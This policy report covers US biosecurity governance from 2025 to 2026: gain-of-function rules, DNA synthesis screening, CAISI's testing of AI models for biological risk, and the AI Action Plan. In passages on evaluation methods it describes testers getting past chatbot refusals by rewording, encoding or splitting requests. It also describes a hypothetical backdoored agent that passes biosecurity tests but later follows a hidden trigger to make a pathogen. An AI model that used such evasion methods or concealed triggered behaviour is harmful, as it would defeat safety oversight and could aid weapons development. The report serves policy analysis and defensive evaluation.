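In the meantime, scientists had to work with the order's own definition. It covers research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, could have "significant societal consequences", and seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes. These include resistance to treatment and a change in the range of hosts a pathogen can infect. Researchers commonly adapt human viruses to mice to test drugs in animals, and grow bacteria alongside antibiotics to see how resistance develops. Either experiment might count, depending on what an agency considered a significant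 consequence, because the order doesn't define the term.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, thought this vagueness could halt large areas of life-science research, but its *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed the screening clause. Gregory Koblentz, who directs biodefence programmes at George Mason University, called the new policy "quite problematic", according to the Schar School's *Gregory Koblentz* (2025). In a July comment listed by EBRC (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium urged OSTP to write a transparent policy that institutions could put into practice. Some experts had the opposite worry, that the ambiguous wording left too much to the heads of agencies such as the NIH, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

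The White House replied that the order would not impede productive research and that the domestic pause would last only until a better policy was ready. It also accused researchers of using subjective readings of earlier policies to evade oversight. That complaint may have been fair, but it was a reason to write a precise definition, and the order's definition leaves a lot open to interpretation.

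### The screening clauses and where they came from

Section 4(b) gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 Framework. The order required the new version to take a "commonsense approach" and encourage suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. Agencies that fund life-science research had to ensure that purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA went through suppliers that followed the new version, and OSTP had to review it at least every four years. OSTP missed the August deadline, and the policy that replaced the Framework is dated 5 November 2026.

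Section 5 dealt with research in laboratories that receive no federal money for it. By 1 November 2025, OSTP had to develop and carry out a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research there, including steps towards screening the DNA and RNA that these laboratories buy. Where the government lacked the legal power to do this, OSTP had to propose legislation to the president by the same date. The section addressed the main limit of the 2024 Framework, its reliance on federal research funding.

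No published document identifies who added these clauses, but most of the wording in Section 4(b) comes from Biden's order on AI. Section 4.4(b) of Executive Order 14110 had also called for a framework to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and its funding condition used nearly the same language. That condition suggested an attestation as one way for a supplier to show compliance, but the 2025 order omits this suggestion. Whoever drafted the clause therefore seems to have worked from Biden's text, kept its aims and deliberately removed the weakest part.

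The available evidence points to Parker. Ten months before the order, he asked Congress to put the 2024 Framework's screening provisions into law and to extend oversight of risky research to institutions without federal funding. His testimony also called for "top-down independent oversight", a phrase that appears in Section 4(a) of the order.

He also knew the people who campaigned for screening. In October 2023 he testified beside Jaime Yassif, who led NTI's biological work, and he spoke at an NTI event for Congress on dual-use research and DNA synthesis. At the event he warned that technologies including AI were developing faster than the government could oversee them. So the likely drafter saw AI as a risk, though he did not use it to justify the order.

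This evidence is circumstantial, and OSTP staff could have proposed the clauses themselves. The 2024 Framework was their document, its purchasing condition had just started, and the administration had to decide what to do with it. Either way, the drafters probably included screening because they saw it as part of laboratory security. The fact sheet criticises the Framework and the dual-use policy together, as policies that "rely on self-reporting".

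### How the enforcement terms work

Section 7 requires agencies to put four enforcement terms into every life-science research contract and grant, and Section 4(b) extends them to screening. For example, the terms could apply if a university accepts an NIH grant containing them and one of its laboratories then buys genes from a supplier that does not screen.

When it accepted the grant, the university agreed that following the order was "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word comes from the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A false statement creates liability only if it is material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. If the university kept claiming grant money while knowing about the purchases, the government could argue that its claims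 were false. An employee could also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any recovery. The university's agreement makes materiality easier to prove but does not prove it alone, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that labelling a requirement a condition of payment is not decisive.

The university also had to certify that it does not take part in or fund dangerous research abroad that breaks the order's policies, a term that has little to do with buying DNA.

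Under the third term, the agency may treat a violation by the grant recipient as a violation by the recipient's employer, so the university could be responsible for the laboratory's purchases. The fourth allows the agency to revoke current funding immediately and bar the researcher or the whole university from federal life-science grants for up to five years. HHS could already impose bans of up to twice that length, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. But even one year without such grants could be ruinous for a research university.

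These penalties are far heavier than any attached to the 2024 Framework's attestation, but they fall on recipients of federal contracts and grants rather than on the suppliers who signed the attestation. A DNA company with no federal award would not sign Section 7's terms. A university that relied in good faith on a supplier's false attestation would not have knowingly made a false claim. The terms therefore give buyers a strong reason to ask for proof of screening but do not make that proof reliable.

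Agencies may also hesitate to use these penalties. Parker had told the Senate that agencies were historically reluctant to punish institutions by cutting their funding, and barring a major university from funding for five years would be a drastic step.

### What EBRC and ARI asked for

The order called for "verifiable" screening but did not say who would verify it or how. EBRC, which was already working on standards with NIST, sent OSTP a response in June 2025. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, Mackelprang (2025) proposed that from 1 January 2026, or April at the latest, federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that had passed an independent test of their sequence screening.

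EBRC compared three ways of checking suppliers.

| Method | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency test | An assessor sends the supplier a set of sequences and grades its screening results | The supplier knows that it is a test, and the test does not cover reporting or record keeping |
| Audit | An outside body examines the supplier's systems, records and past decisions | The supplier has to open private information, and the findings depend on accurate records |
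| Stress test | An outside body places orders through the supplier's normal sales channels | The orders are difficult to arrange, and some could end in needless reports to the FBI |

EBRC recommended the proficiency test because it was almost ready. NIST had built a set of test sequences, and companies generally supported the pass mark. Assessors would use only undisputed examples of sequences of concern. EBRC thought that nobody could yet fairly measure performance on customer checks, reports to the FBI, record keeping and data security, so suppliers would instead attest to these in a "Declaration of Adherence". EBRC estimated that, with enough money and staff, NIST and its partners could have a test of customer screening ready in 12 to 18 months.

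ARI asked for more in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025), which argued that attestation had left dangerous gaps and proposed that accredited private companies audit suppliers and place test orders. Over time, the testers would try to disguise their identities and split dangerous sequences into pieces. ARI also wanted the purchasing rule to cover everything a federally funded institution bought, including with private money. It read the order as already requiring this, but the text is less clear.

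ARI wanted OSTP to shorten the screening window to 50 letters by 13 October 2025, a year earlier than planned. It proposed a shared database to catch customers who split an order between companies, which would use cryptography to find suspicious patterns without revealing one supplier's customers to another. It also wanted to require makers of benchtop synthesizers to build in a feature that sends records of what each machine makes to a monitoring system.

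EBRC's plan was more practical for the first year. ARI's date for 50-letter screening came only ten weeks after the new framework was due, which would have left suppliers little time to adapt. But a proficiency test shows only that a company can recognise a dangerous sequence when it knows it is being tested. It would not have shown how suppliers handle a real order from a plausible customer, which was the concern raised by the disguised 1918 influenza orders. ARI was right to want that tested too, and EBRC had begun its own stress test and asked the government to support such work.

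ARI also recommended prizes and partnerships to develop screening that predicts what a sequence does, to catch AI-designed variants that current tools might miss.

ARI's other long-term concern was that a future president could undo the whole arrangement. It urged OSTP to encourage Congress to put the funding condition into law and extend screening to buyers without federal money, presenting this as a way to secure the Trump administration's "lasting impact". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* (2025), which the Republican Tim Burchett had already introduced on 3 June, would give the order itself the force of law.

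## From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI: testing models for biological risk

The Commerce Department kept testing AI models for biological risk after January 2025, although the executive order behind much of that work had been revoked. The testing body, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

### AISI's biological work

The Biden administration announced AISI on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Its parent agency, NIST, does not regulate companies, so AISI depended on developers' cooperation from the start.

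On 29 August 2024 AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to give it access to their major new models before and after public release. AISI and its British counterpart then tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December 2024. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The biology tests measured how well the models handled practical research tasks, which fall short of making a weapon, and the institutes stressed that their findings were preliminary.

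In November 2024 AISI also set up an interagency taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). It included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. This was useful for testing biological risk because those agencies and the Energy Department's national laboratories, not NIST, hold most of the government's knowledge of biological weapons.

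AISI had also started to look at biological design models. In October 2024 it asked for public comments on AI models built for chemistry and biology, including how to assess their potential for misuse and which safeguards were practical. Comments closed on 3 December, seven weeks before the change of government. In January 2025 AISI added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse to its draft guidance for developers, but the guidance dealt mainly with general-purpose models. AISI does not seem to have issued anything specific to design models.

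### The June 2025 mandate

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out six functions for CAISI. The second, which covers biology, is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The evaluations should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

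Commerce listed biological risk among the "demonstrable" risks but did not define the term. It seems to mean dangers that a tester can measure today, as opposed to more speculative ones, such as a model escaping human control.

Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security described AISI's earlier duties most fully. The table compares those duties, and what AISI did in practice, with CAISI's June 2025 functions.

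| Function | AISI in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | Main federal contact for voluntary testing | Main federal contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Biological and chemical risk | Voluntary tests before release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations | Kept, with new wording |
| Cyber risk | Voluntary tests before release | The same, and first on the list of risks | Kept |
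| Models acting harmfully on their own | Part of the voluntary tests | Not listed | Dropped from the text |
| Harassment and impersonation | Part of the planned guidance for developers | Not listed | Dropped from the text |
| Guidance and standards | Safety, security and trustworthiness | Security, and voluntary standards written with industry | Narrower |
| Work with other agencies | TRAINS | Joint evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and OSTP | Kept |
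| Foreign AI systems | No comparable duty | Evaluations of adversaries' models, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with other countries' safety institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and US dominance of standards | Largely new purpose |

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, ARI's response to the announcement, called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since CAISI would uphold national security standards without limiting innovators by them. MacKenzie's reading better fits the text on biology, while Carvao's fits the rest of the mandate, where the word "safety" has almost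 disappeared.

CAISI's new name is weak evidence that its purpose changed. The UK's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute four months earlier and kept testing models for biological risk.

For its first year, CAISI had two public instructions on biological testing, the October 2024 memorandum and Lutnick's statement. The memorandum stayed in force until 5 June 2026. After that, CAISI still had the statement and some tasks from the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The statement was a press release, so a future commerce secretary could replace it by issuing another.

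### How a biological evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a specific worry, for example that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through growing and handling a virus. Evaluators break the process into steps and write tasks for the steps where people usually get stuck. To avoid spreading dangerous knowledge, they often use harmless tasks that require the same skills, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol.

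The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers. LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions, tests whether models can interpret DNA sequences, correct protocols and plan cloning experiments. Suppose a test has 200 questions with four options each. A model that guessed would get about 50 right. If trained biologists average 130 and the model gets 150, it probably knows more of the relevant material than they do. Evaluators may then repeat the test, letting the model use a search engine or sequence-analysis software, because a score without tools can understate what a user could get from the model.

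A high score does not show that the model would help a novice, who lacks hands-on skill and may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Uplift studies measure that help more directly. Researchers randomly give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets with a task. Such studies can take months, which is a problem when a company wants to release a model in a few weeks.

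Evaluators also test safeguards. Most chatbots refuse a plain request for help with a weapon, so testers reword the request, encode it or split it into innocent-looking parts. To test capability, they ideally use a version of the model without these refusals. Otherwise a low score might only mean that the model refused to answer, and it could still help someone who found a way around the refusals.

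Biological design models need other testing methods. Evaluators have to predict in software, or check in a laboratory, whether a proposed sequence would work. Building a dangerous sequence would create the hazard they are worried about, so they have to use harmless substitutes and accept some uncertainty.

### What companies share and what CAISI can compel

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through testing agreements with developers, which by May 2026 included Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said that testing would focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, repeating wording from 2025. CAISI also kept TRAINS, the taskforce from 2024, to assess the models.

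The government did not disclose the terms of the agreements or say what it would do about a bad test result. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Commerce removed the section about the agreements from its website in May without explanation. The removal does not mean the agreements ended, but it left outsiders with even less information. They can't tell, for instance, whether CAISI receives models without their usual refusals.

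The known agreements are all with developers of general-purpose models. Google also builds biological models, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, but nothing public shows that its agreement covers them. Universities and small companies that train biological design models appear to have no agreement with CAISI.

CAISI has no power to make a developer hand over a model, wait for test results or fix a problem. As Transformer points out, no federal official has to listen to it either. This arrangement has some merit, since a company may be more open with a body that can't punish it, but it works only while companies want to cooperate.

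Other parts of the Commerce Department do have binding powers. In 2026 the department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on its abilities. Neither CAISI nor Fall had much influence on the outcome, which emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

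In principle, Commerce could use the same controls on a model with dangerous biological capabilities, but the Mythos case gives little reason to expect that a CAISI evaluation would determine whether it did.

### What CAISI has published

CAISI's published evaluations contain little on biological weapons. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and censorship. In April 2026 it evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the short notice on NIST's website does not mention biology.

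This is a missed opportunity. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI can test them for biological risk without anyone's permission. The results would also be unusually valuable, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer can't recall copies they have downloaded.

CAISI's other public work in this period was mostly about security and government use. NIST lists a report on monitoring AI systems after release, a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and an arrangement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that agencies buy. In February 2026 CAISI launched a programme on AI agents, which are systems that can act on a user's behalf. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists the programme's priorities as industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

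The best public evidence of biological testing comes from the companies. In September 2025 Anthropic described how CAISI and the British institute had attacked the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological and other weapons, and how it had fixed weaknesses they found. OpenAI's account that month is weaker evidence of biological testing by CAISI, which had looked for security flaws in ChatGPT agent while the British institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse.

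By mid-2026 even this evidence had become scarcer. Developers publish a safety report called a system card with each major model. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered, but none that CAISI did. Companies choose what to include in these cards, so CAISI may have found problems that the companies left out or that the government wanted to keep private. Even so, CAISI's public record compares poorly with 2024, when the American and British institutes published their results together.

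In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reports. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The public has no way of knowing whether CAISI has found since June that a model could help make a biological weapon.

### Budget, staff and leadership

CAISI is small for its workload. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer estimates that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

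Staff quality is less of a concern. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later. In November CAISI still had no permanent head, and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director.

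By then it also had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 29 September Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. This report uses CAISI for simplicity.

A change in whom CAISI reports to could matter more than its new name. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings, including those on biological weapons, to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could be right, since a finding on biological weapons might reach the president sooner but never be made public.

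### The June 2026 order on frontier AI

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up voluntary government access to advanced models, covers only cyber risk. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the order was a response to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws much faster than people.

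The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets a developer ask whether a model under development meets the cyber threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

Neither biology nor CAISI appears in the order. The Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense) and Homeland Security run the process and must consult Commerce through the director of NIST. A May draft had left Commerce out of the consultation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. CAISI may do more in practice than the order specifies. Transformer cites reports that it would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

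David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the framework should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". Nothing in the order stops the government from asking to test such a model for biological risk too, but the developer would have to agree, and the access terms may limit how officials use the model.

The time limit would also restrict biological testing. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and Sacks praised the cut to 30 because companies could comply without delaying a release. Thirty days is enough to run question sets and attack a model's safeguards, but probably not enough to study whether the model helps novices do better in the laboratory.

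### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Biological risk came up again in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The conservative outlet The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The companies promised to monitor their models in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" during both training and use. These areas are almost exactly the three risks in CAISI's mandate, in the same order.

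The monitoring is the first of four layers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the others as an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports. A company that followed all four would have someone outside the firm check its biological safeguards, which goes further than testing its own model.

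But each company can choose its auditor and its tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. None of the four layers involves CAISI. One company could test whether its model helps novices with laboratory work while another uses only multiple-choice questions, and both could claim to have kept their promise. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so their methods may converge.

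The accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press. Crowell & Moring compares it with the voluntary commitments Biden obtained from AI companies in July and September 2023. The federal approach to biological risk in advanced models is therefore roughly back where it was before Executive Order 14110, relying on company promises rather than a reporting duty. The promised controls are more detailed than in 2023, and the models are much more capable.

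On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around 1 February 2027. Its four leaders come from the intelligence community, the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the federal personnel office, and none comes from Commerce.

At its first meeting in mid-October, the Force reportedly asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study risks. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists the study's three areas as "biosecurity and dual-use applications", cybersecurity and control of models. RedState is a partisan site and seems to be the only source for this list, though the White House has confirmed that Trump asked the council for a report on risks.

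Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that Sacks leads the council and that the study will draw on outside experts, including Nobel laureates. The Force also set up committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, but none specifically on biology. The task force that the Justice Department created on 5 November is not specifically about biology either. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as aimed at foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud.

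### Bills to give CAISI a basis in law

No statute requires CAISI to exist or to test models for biological risk, though several bills would establish it by statute. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced on 26 February 2026, is the clearest of these on biology. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, it would write CAISI into law and require safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. A Senate committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, so support for a permanent testing body predates the current administration, and it now comes from both parties.

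In the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act reached the committee stage in late June. Transformer reports that it would write CAISI's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Supporters wanted more money, but House rules bar such bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. The bill would also commission a study on whether CAISI should leave NIST and have stronger powers. Some members had discussed moving it to the Energy Department, which has national security expertise and computing resources. The move would suit biological testing, because the department's laboratories already take part in TRAINS.

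A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override state AI laws. Most Democrats thought this provision too broad, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

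Crowell & Moring describe the FRONTIER Act as including many of the accord's principles, such as internal risk management and third-party evaluation. If it passed with biosecurity among the risks that companies had to manage, it would do more than codifying CAISI could, because it would place the duty on developers.

None of these bills seems to have become law by December 2026. Any that have not been enacted when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

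### How much of the biological mandate survived

There is good evidence that CAISI acted on its biological mandate. In October 2025, four months after the renaming, it selected Signature Science to develop tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities and safety. Signature Science (2025) announced that CAISI could place orders worth up to $3 million, almost a third of the agency's annual allocation. Two people familiar with CAISI also told Transformer in mid-2026 that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden.

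The case that only the wording survived relies on CAISI's stated priorities and the government's response to new models. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI: AI adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Biological testing could fit under secure deployment, but the list does not mention biological risk, one of the three risks named in the mandate. Three months later, the White House designed its new arrangement for frontier models around hacking.

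This suggests that cybersecurity has displaced biology more in presidential policy than in CAISI's work. The difference is understandable, because Mythos gave officials a concrete demonstration of cyber risk, while the evidence on biological risk still comes mostly from tests and expert judgement. But the government should not wait for a comparable demonstration in biology, because a pathogen can't be patched like software.

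On balance, the mandate to test models for biological risk survived in substance at least until spring 2026. Since CAISI stopped publishing, the evidence for any continuing biological work has been mostly second-hand. If CAISI found that a new model would help a novice make a pathogen, neither the developer nor the White House would have to publish the finding or act on it.

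## The biosecurity section of the July 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which makes recommendations to federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan's web page lists "Invest in Biosecurity" as the last heading under international diplomacy and security.

The plan's biosecurity section is only about 200 words long. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy, lists three recommended actions: require federally funded institutions to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders, help suppliers share data on suspicious customers, and test AI models for national security risks.

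Early on, the plan credits Trump with revoking Executive Order 14110, which it claims "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The biosecurity section then recommends a stricter version of that order's rule on buying DNA and repeats its reasoning that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. In April 2024 OSTP had presented the 2024 Framework as a way to manage the risks of AI in synthetic biology. Executive Order 14292 kept the screening of DNA orders but did not mention AI, so the plan restored the link between them.

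### Authors and legal force

CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI* names three authors for the plan: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, in his second role as national security adviser. Executive Order 14179 had given them 180 days to write it. Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan* credits Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, as the main staff drafter.

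None of this shows who argued for the biosecurity section. Outside groups had asked for something like it, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), which urged the administration to preserve the 2024 Framework. Sacks has since returned to the subject as leader of the presidential advisory council that is reportedly studying AI and biosecurity.

The plan has little legal force. Its introduction, which Chiang reproduces, states its objective as "to articulate policy recommendations", and the actions are listed under "Recommended Policy Actions". The biosecurity section sets no deadlines and provides no money, and an agency that ignored one of its actions would break no law. The law firm Akin Gump, in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (Akin Gump, 2025), calls the actions "directives", which is reasonable in practice because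 agency heads work for the president.

The plan does not bind companies. The screening recommendation would affect a DNA supplier only if agencies wrote it into their grants and the supplier's customers then asked for proof of screening. An AI developer could still refuse to let CAISI test its models.

Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, on the AI that agencies buy, data centres and AI exports. These set deadlines, such as 90 days for the Commerce Department to establish an export programme, but none dealt with biosecurity. This mattered little for screening, because Executive Order 14292 already required a new framework by 3 August, eleven days after the plan came out. No order required action on the proposal for sharing customer data.

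### Screening with enforcement instead of attestation

Under the first action, all institutions with federal funding for scientific research would have to use suppliers and synthesis machines with robust sequence screening and customer checks. Enforcement mechanisms would replace reliance on "voluntary attestation".

*Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, traces both parts to earlier orders. The funding condition came from Executive Order 14110, and Executive Order 14292 renewed it in 2025. The emphasis on enforcement also matches the 2025 order.

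Under the 2024 Framework, a laboratory could meet its obligation by finding a supplier's attestation on the supplier's website, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024). The plan rejects that approach, which makes it clearer than Executive Order 14292, where the word "verifiable" could be read in more than one way. The plan identifies the right problem but leaves OSTP to work out who would check suppliers, how they would do it, and what would happen to a supplier that failed. The 2025 order's penalties fall on buyers and did not settle these questions.

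The plan's wording is also broader than the earlier rules, which applied to federal money for the life sciences. Suppose a university's only federal grant is for astronomy, while donations pay for its biology department. The 2024 Framework would not have covered the biologists' orders. Read literally, the plan would, because the university receives federal money for scientific research. The 2026 Policy returned to the narrower scope. It covers recipients of federal life-science funding, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

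The plan's rule does not cover start-ups that receive no federal research money. On this point the plan is weaker than Executive Order 14292, which called for a strategy to cover such buyers.

The section's introduction calls for working with allies to get other countries to adopt screening, but none of the three actions addresses this. A purchasing rule could still have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* suggests that such market incentives, rather than diplomacy, may spread screening internationally.

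### Sharing data on suspicious customers

The second recommended action is the only one with no clear precedent in either executive order. OSTP would bring government and industry together to develop a way for DNA suppliers to share data so they can identify "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers".

Suppose a man orders a gene from one supplier and claims to work at a university. The university has no record of him, so the supplier refuses the order. He then tries a second supplier with a better cover story. Unless the suppliers share data, the second can't know that the first refused him.

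Hopkins thinks the action is meant to address the harder problem of customers who split a dangerous order between companies. Each supplier sees only its own piece, which may look harmless. The 2024 Framework included some measures against split orders, but she thinks it did not fully address them.

Suppliers mainly need to share names and reasons for refusal to catch the man with the false affiliation. Catching a split order is harder because someone has to compare the sequences that customers buy from different companies, and those sequences can reveal valuable commercial research. The plan mentions only customers, so a simple list of refused buyers might satisfy it without solving the problem of split orders.

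Hopkins proposes that NIST designate or accredit an outside body to run a database. Suppliers would report possible pieces of dangerous sequences and other suspicious behaviour, and the outside body would look for connections. Suppliers could not search the database, so they could not see what customers had bought from their competitors. She expects Congress would probably have to fund the database.

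This is a sensible design, though it would depend heavily on the security of one organisation. ARI's cryptographic proposal might reduce that risk. Either system would also need a way to correct mistakes. If one supplier wrongly flagged a scientist, every other supplier might turn that scientist away, and the plan doesn't provide for appeals.

### Testing models for biological risk

The third action is to build and update national security evaluations of AI through CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions. The plan repeats this action word for word from its preceding section, on frontier models (the most advanced AI systems).

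That section warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new risks, including in the development of chemical and biological weapons. Because American companies lead in AI, it treats the dangers of their models as a preview of what foreign adversaries will later have. It recommends that CAISI test these models with developers and with agencies that have relevant weapons expertise, and that agencies recruit leading AI researchers.

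Little of this was new. Executive Order 14110 had directed NIST to work on benchmarks for biological capabilities, and Hopkins connects the frontier-model passage to Biden's October 2024 memorandum and to the announcement that created CAISI. The plan mainly added the support of three senior Trump White House officials for this work.

The instruction to keep the evaluations up to date matters because a reassuring result from 2025 may not apply to later models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis of a 2025 laboratory study of whether chatbots help novices. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a research organisation, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which held the novices back along with their lack of hands-on skill. Better models could remove the obstacle of incorrect advice even if novices still lacked that skill.

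Hopkins advises CAISI to concentrate on risks that could lead to a pandemic. She would first choose the outcomes to prevent, then identify the AI capabilities that could contribute to them, and only then design tests. Leading AI companies already run many expensive biological evaluations, and she fears that copying them would draw attention to less serious dangers. This is good advice for an agency with CAISI's budget, but it would leave smaller attacks, such as poisoning with a toxin, mostly to the companies' own tests.

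The plan also recommends that CAISI examine foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors. Hopkins imagines a state building an AI agent that behaves well in biosecurity tests but later follows a hidden instruction to make a dangerous pathogen when a scientist asks for something harmless. The scenario is speculative, but an evaluation that looked only at the agent's answers could miss the backdoor.

### Where the plan is stronger, weaker or silent

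The table compares the plan with the two executive orders.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14292 (May 2025) | AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying DNA from suppliers that screen | Condition of federal life-science funding | Condition renewed | All institutions with federal funding for scientific research | Stronger on scope |
| Proof that suppliers screen | Attestation suggested, with stress tests | "Verifiable" screening, with penalties for buyers | Enforcement instead of attestation | Stronger in aim, but no method |
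| Buyers with no federal research money | No requirement | Strategy and possible legislation | No provision | Weaker than the 2025 order |
| Sharing data on customers | No provision | No provision | OSTP to develop a mechanism | New |
| Tests of AI for biological risk | NIST guidance and benchmarks | No provision | Evaluations led by CAISI | Continued |
| Reports from AI developers | Required | No provision | No provision | Silent |
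| Threshold for biological design models | 10²³ training operations | No provision | No provision | Silent |
| Security reviews of federal data | Required | No provision | Some controls on restricted data | Weaker |

The plan has no provisions on reporting because its general approach is to avoid new duties on AI companies. CAISI therefore depends on developers to come forward. The plan also sets no threshold and never defines "frontier AI systems", a term that usually means the largest general-purpose models.

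According to Hopkins, training Evo 2, a biological design model from February 2025, took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than 22 times the old threshold for biological models but about 2% of the general threshold of 10²⁶. A policy that selects models by overall size would therefore probably overlook Evo 2, although it was the largest biological model when Hopkins wrote.

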